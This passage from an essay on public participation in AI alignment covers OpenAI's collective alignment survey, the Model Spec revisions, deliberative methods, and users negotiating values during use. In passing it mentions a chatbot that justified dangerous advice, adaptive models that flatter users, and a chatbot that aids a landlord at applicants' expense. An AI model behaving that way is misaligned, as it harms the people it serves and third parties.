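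An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had earlier learned from data on human preferences, so it may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

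Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The models could get through far more material, but a researcher noticed subtler points, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes affected the guidance on political content.

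The reviewers had some good reasons for not simply doing what participants wanted. For instance, they considered whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. A participant ranking four answers to one request had little reason to think about that. But OpenAI alone decided which reasons were good enough, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

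### Whether the changes lasted

In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a Spec reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two philosophically and practically similar. The changes from the survey may therefore survive in substance, but a general similarity can't show whether any particular change does. If OpenAI kept something like Mushkani's participation ledger, participants could look up what happened to each change.

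A change that survives would still affect only what the models are supposed to do. In OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

It is also unclear how much control the public is meant to have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* named collective alignment as one way to help achieve this. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Members of the public who don't use the product have no role in this arrangement. The survey let about 1,000 people advise OpenAI, which is what Arnstein called consultation.

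### From discussion to votes, and back again

A survey of 1,000 people can estimate how common a view is much more reliably than a workshop for 12. If a third of a workshop wants silence at home, the share in the whole country could be very different. With 1,000 people chosen at random, the figure would usually be accurate to within about three percentage points. Anthropic's and OpenAI's samples were less representative than a random sample, since Anthropic left out people who knew nothing about generative AI and OpenAI left out people who couldn't read English. But both covered a far wider range of people than most workshops do.

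They also lost some of what a discussion can reveal. Most voters would probably agree that an AI should respect people's "lived experience", but a chatbot used that phrase to justify dangerous advice it gave a participant in a study by Arzberger and colleagues. Someone who ran studies with vulnerable people could see what was wrong with that advice.

Survey participants also learn less about each other than the Pittsburgh food charity's staff and volunteers did. On Polis, people who read a statement that surprises them can't ask its author to explain it.

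It is also harder for participants to change the question in Polis than in a workshop. Polis lets people add statements, but Huang and colleagues removed those that their training method couldn't put into effect. One was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 couldn't do. Workshop participants could have spent an hour discussing whether an AI should ever do this, and to whom it should report. That discussion would be useful now that AI agents can send emails.

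Companies could combine workshops with large surveys. Workshops with teachers, patients or researchers would supply the difficult cases, and a survey would show how much people agreed on each one. The cases that divided people most would then go to a group with enough time to discuss them.

A citizens' assembly could help guide a widely used AI model. Its organisers use a lottery to choose members who resemble the wider population, give them several days to question experts and talk, and ask them for recommendations. As in a workshop, members can learn about the subject and challenge the question they are asked. The lottery also stops organisers from inviting only people they know. But an assembly of 100 people can't include every group the model affects.

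Assemblies also need someone who will act on their recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn Side Road or Highway* describes a symposium in February 2025 whose projects ranged from designing AI tools with communities in Namibia to involving large numbers of citizens in AI strategy. A government that asks citizens about its strategy can carry out what they recommend, but it has much less control over a chatbot owned by a company in another country.

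Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data, campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for such assemblies, so it is too early to say whether the assemblies would change how any model behaves.

Companies can organise large discussions themselves, as Meta and Stanford University have done with forums that reached thousands of people. Young, in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, objects that these discussions stay abstract and may dilute the views of the people AI affects most. She would start with those people and develop the technology around the problems they identify. This would make a system more useful to them, but the company wouldn't learn what everyone else wants from the same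 model.

### Negotiating values during use

OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. Another approach is to let people work out what they want from a model while they use it, perhaps with controls like those that Arzberger and colleagues' participants designed. This is attractive for a general-purpose model because the user supplies the context that the developer lacks. A teacher, for example, can tell the model that it is being too gentle about a pupil's mistakes without having to rank respect against clarity in general.

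OpenAI's Spec already lets users override some of its principles but not others. The October 2026 version also explains how a model should use earlier conversations to understand what someone wants. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

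But negotiation takes effort and skill. Even the academics in Arzberger and colleagues' study, who had a facilitator, often struggled to say which value was at stake. Someone with chest pain at midnight will probably accept whatever the model does by default. A model that adapts to its user may also start to flatter them, and the user may like it.

People outside a conversation have no say in what the user and the model negotiate. A landlord and a chatbot could agree on a way of choosing tenants that suits the landlord, without hearing from the applicants. Some harms also appear only when many people make the same choice. One campaigner who asks for a message tailored to one voter does little damage, but thousands doing so might change an election.

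Groups could deal with some of these problems by reviewing a system after its release. Mushkani and colleagues call this phase of development "co-maintenance" and propose repeated review sessions with the community. This is easier for a system that serves one city than for a chatbot used worldwide. But the organisations in Suresh and colleagues' middle layer could hold such reviews for their own fields. A patients' organisation, for example, could study how chatbots answer questions about chest pain, and find bad advice that the people who received it didn't recognise. It would need to see real conversations, which the company holds and patients may not want to share.
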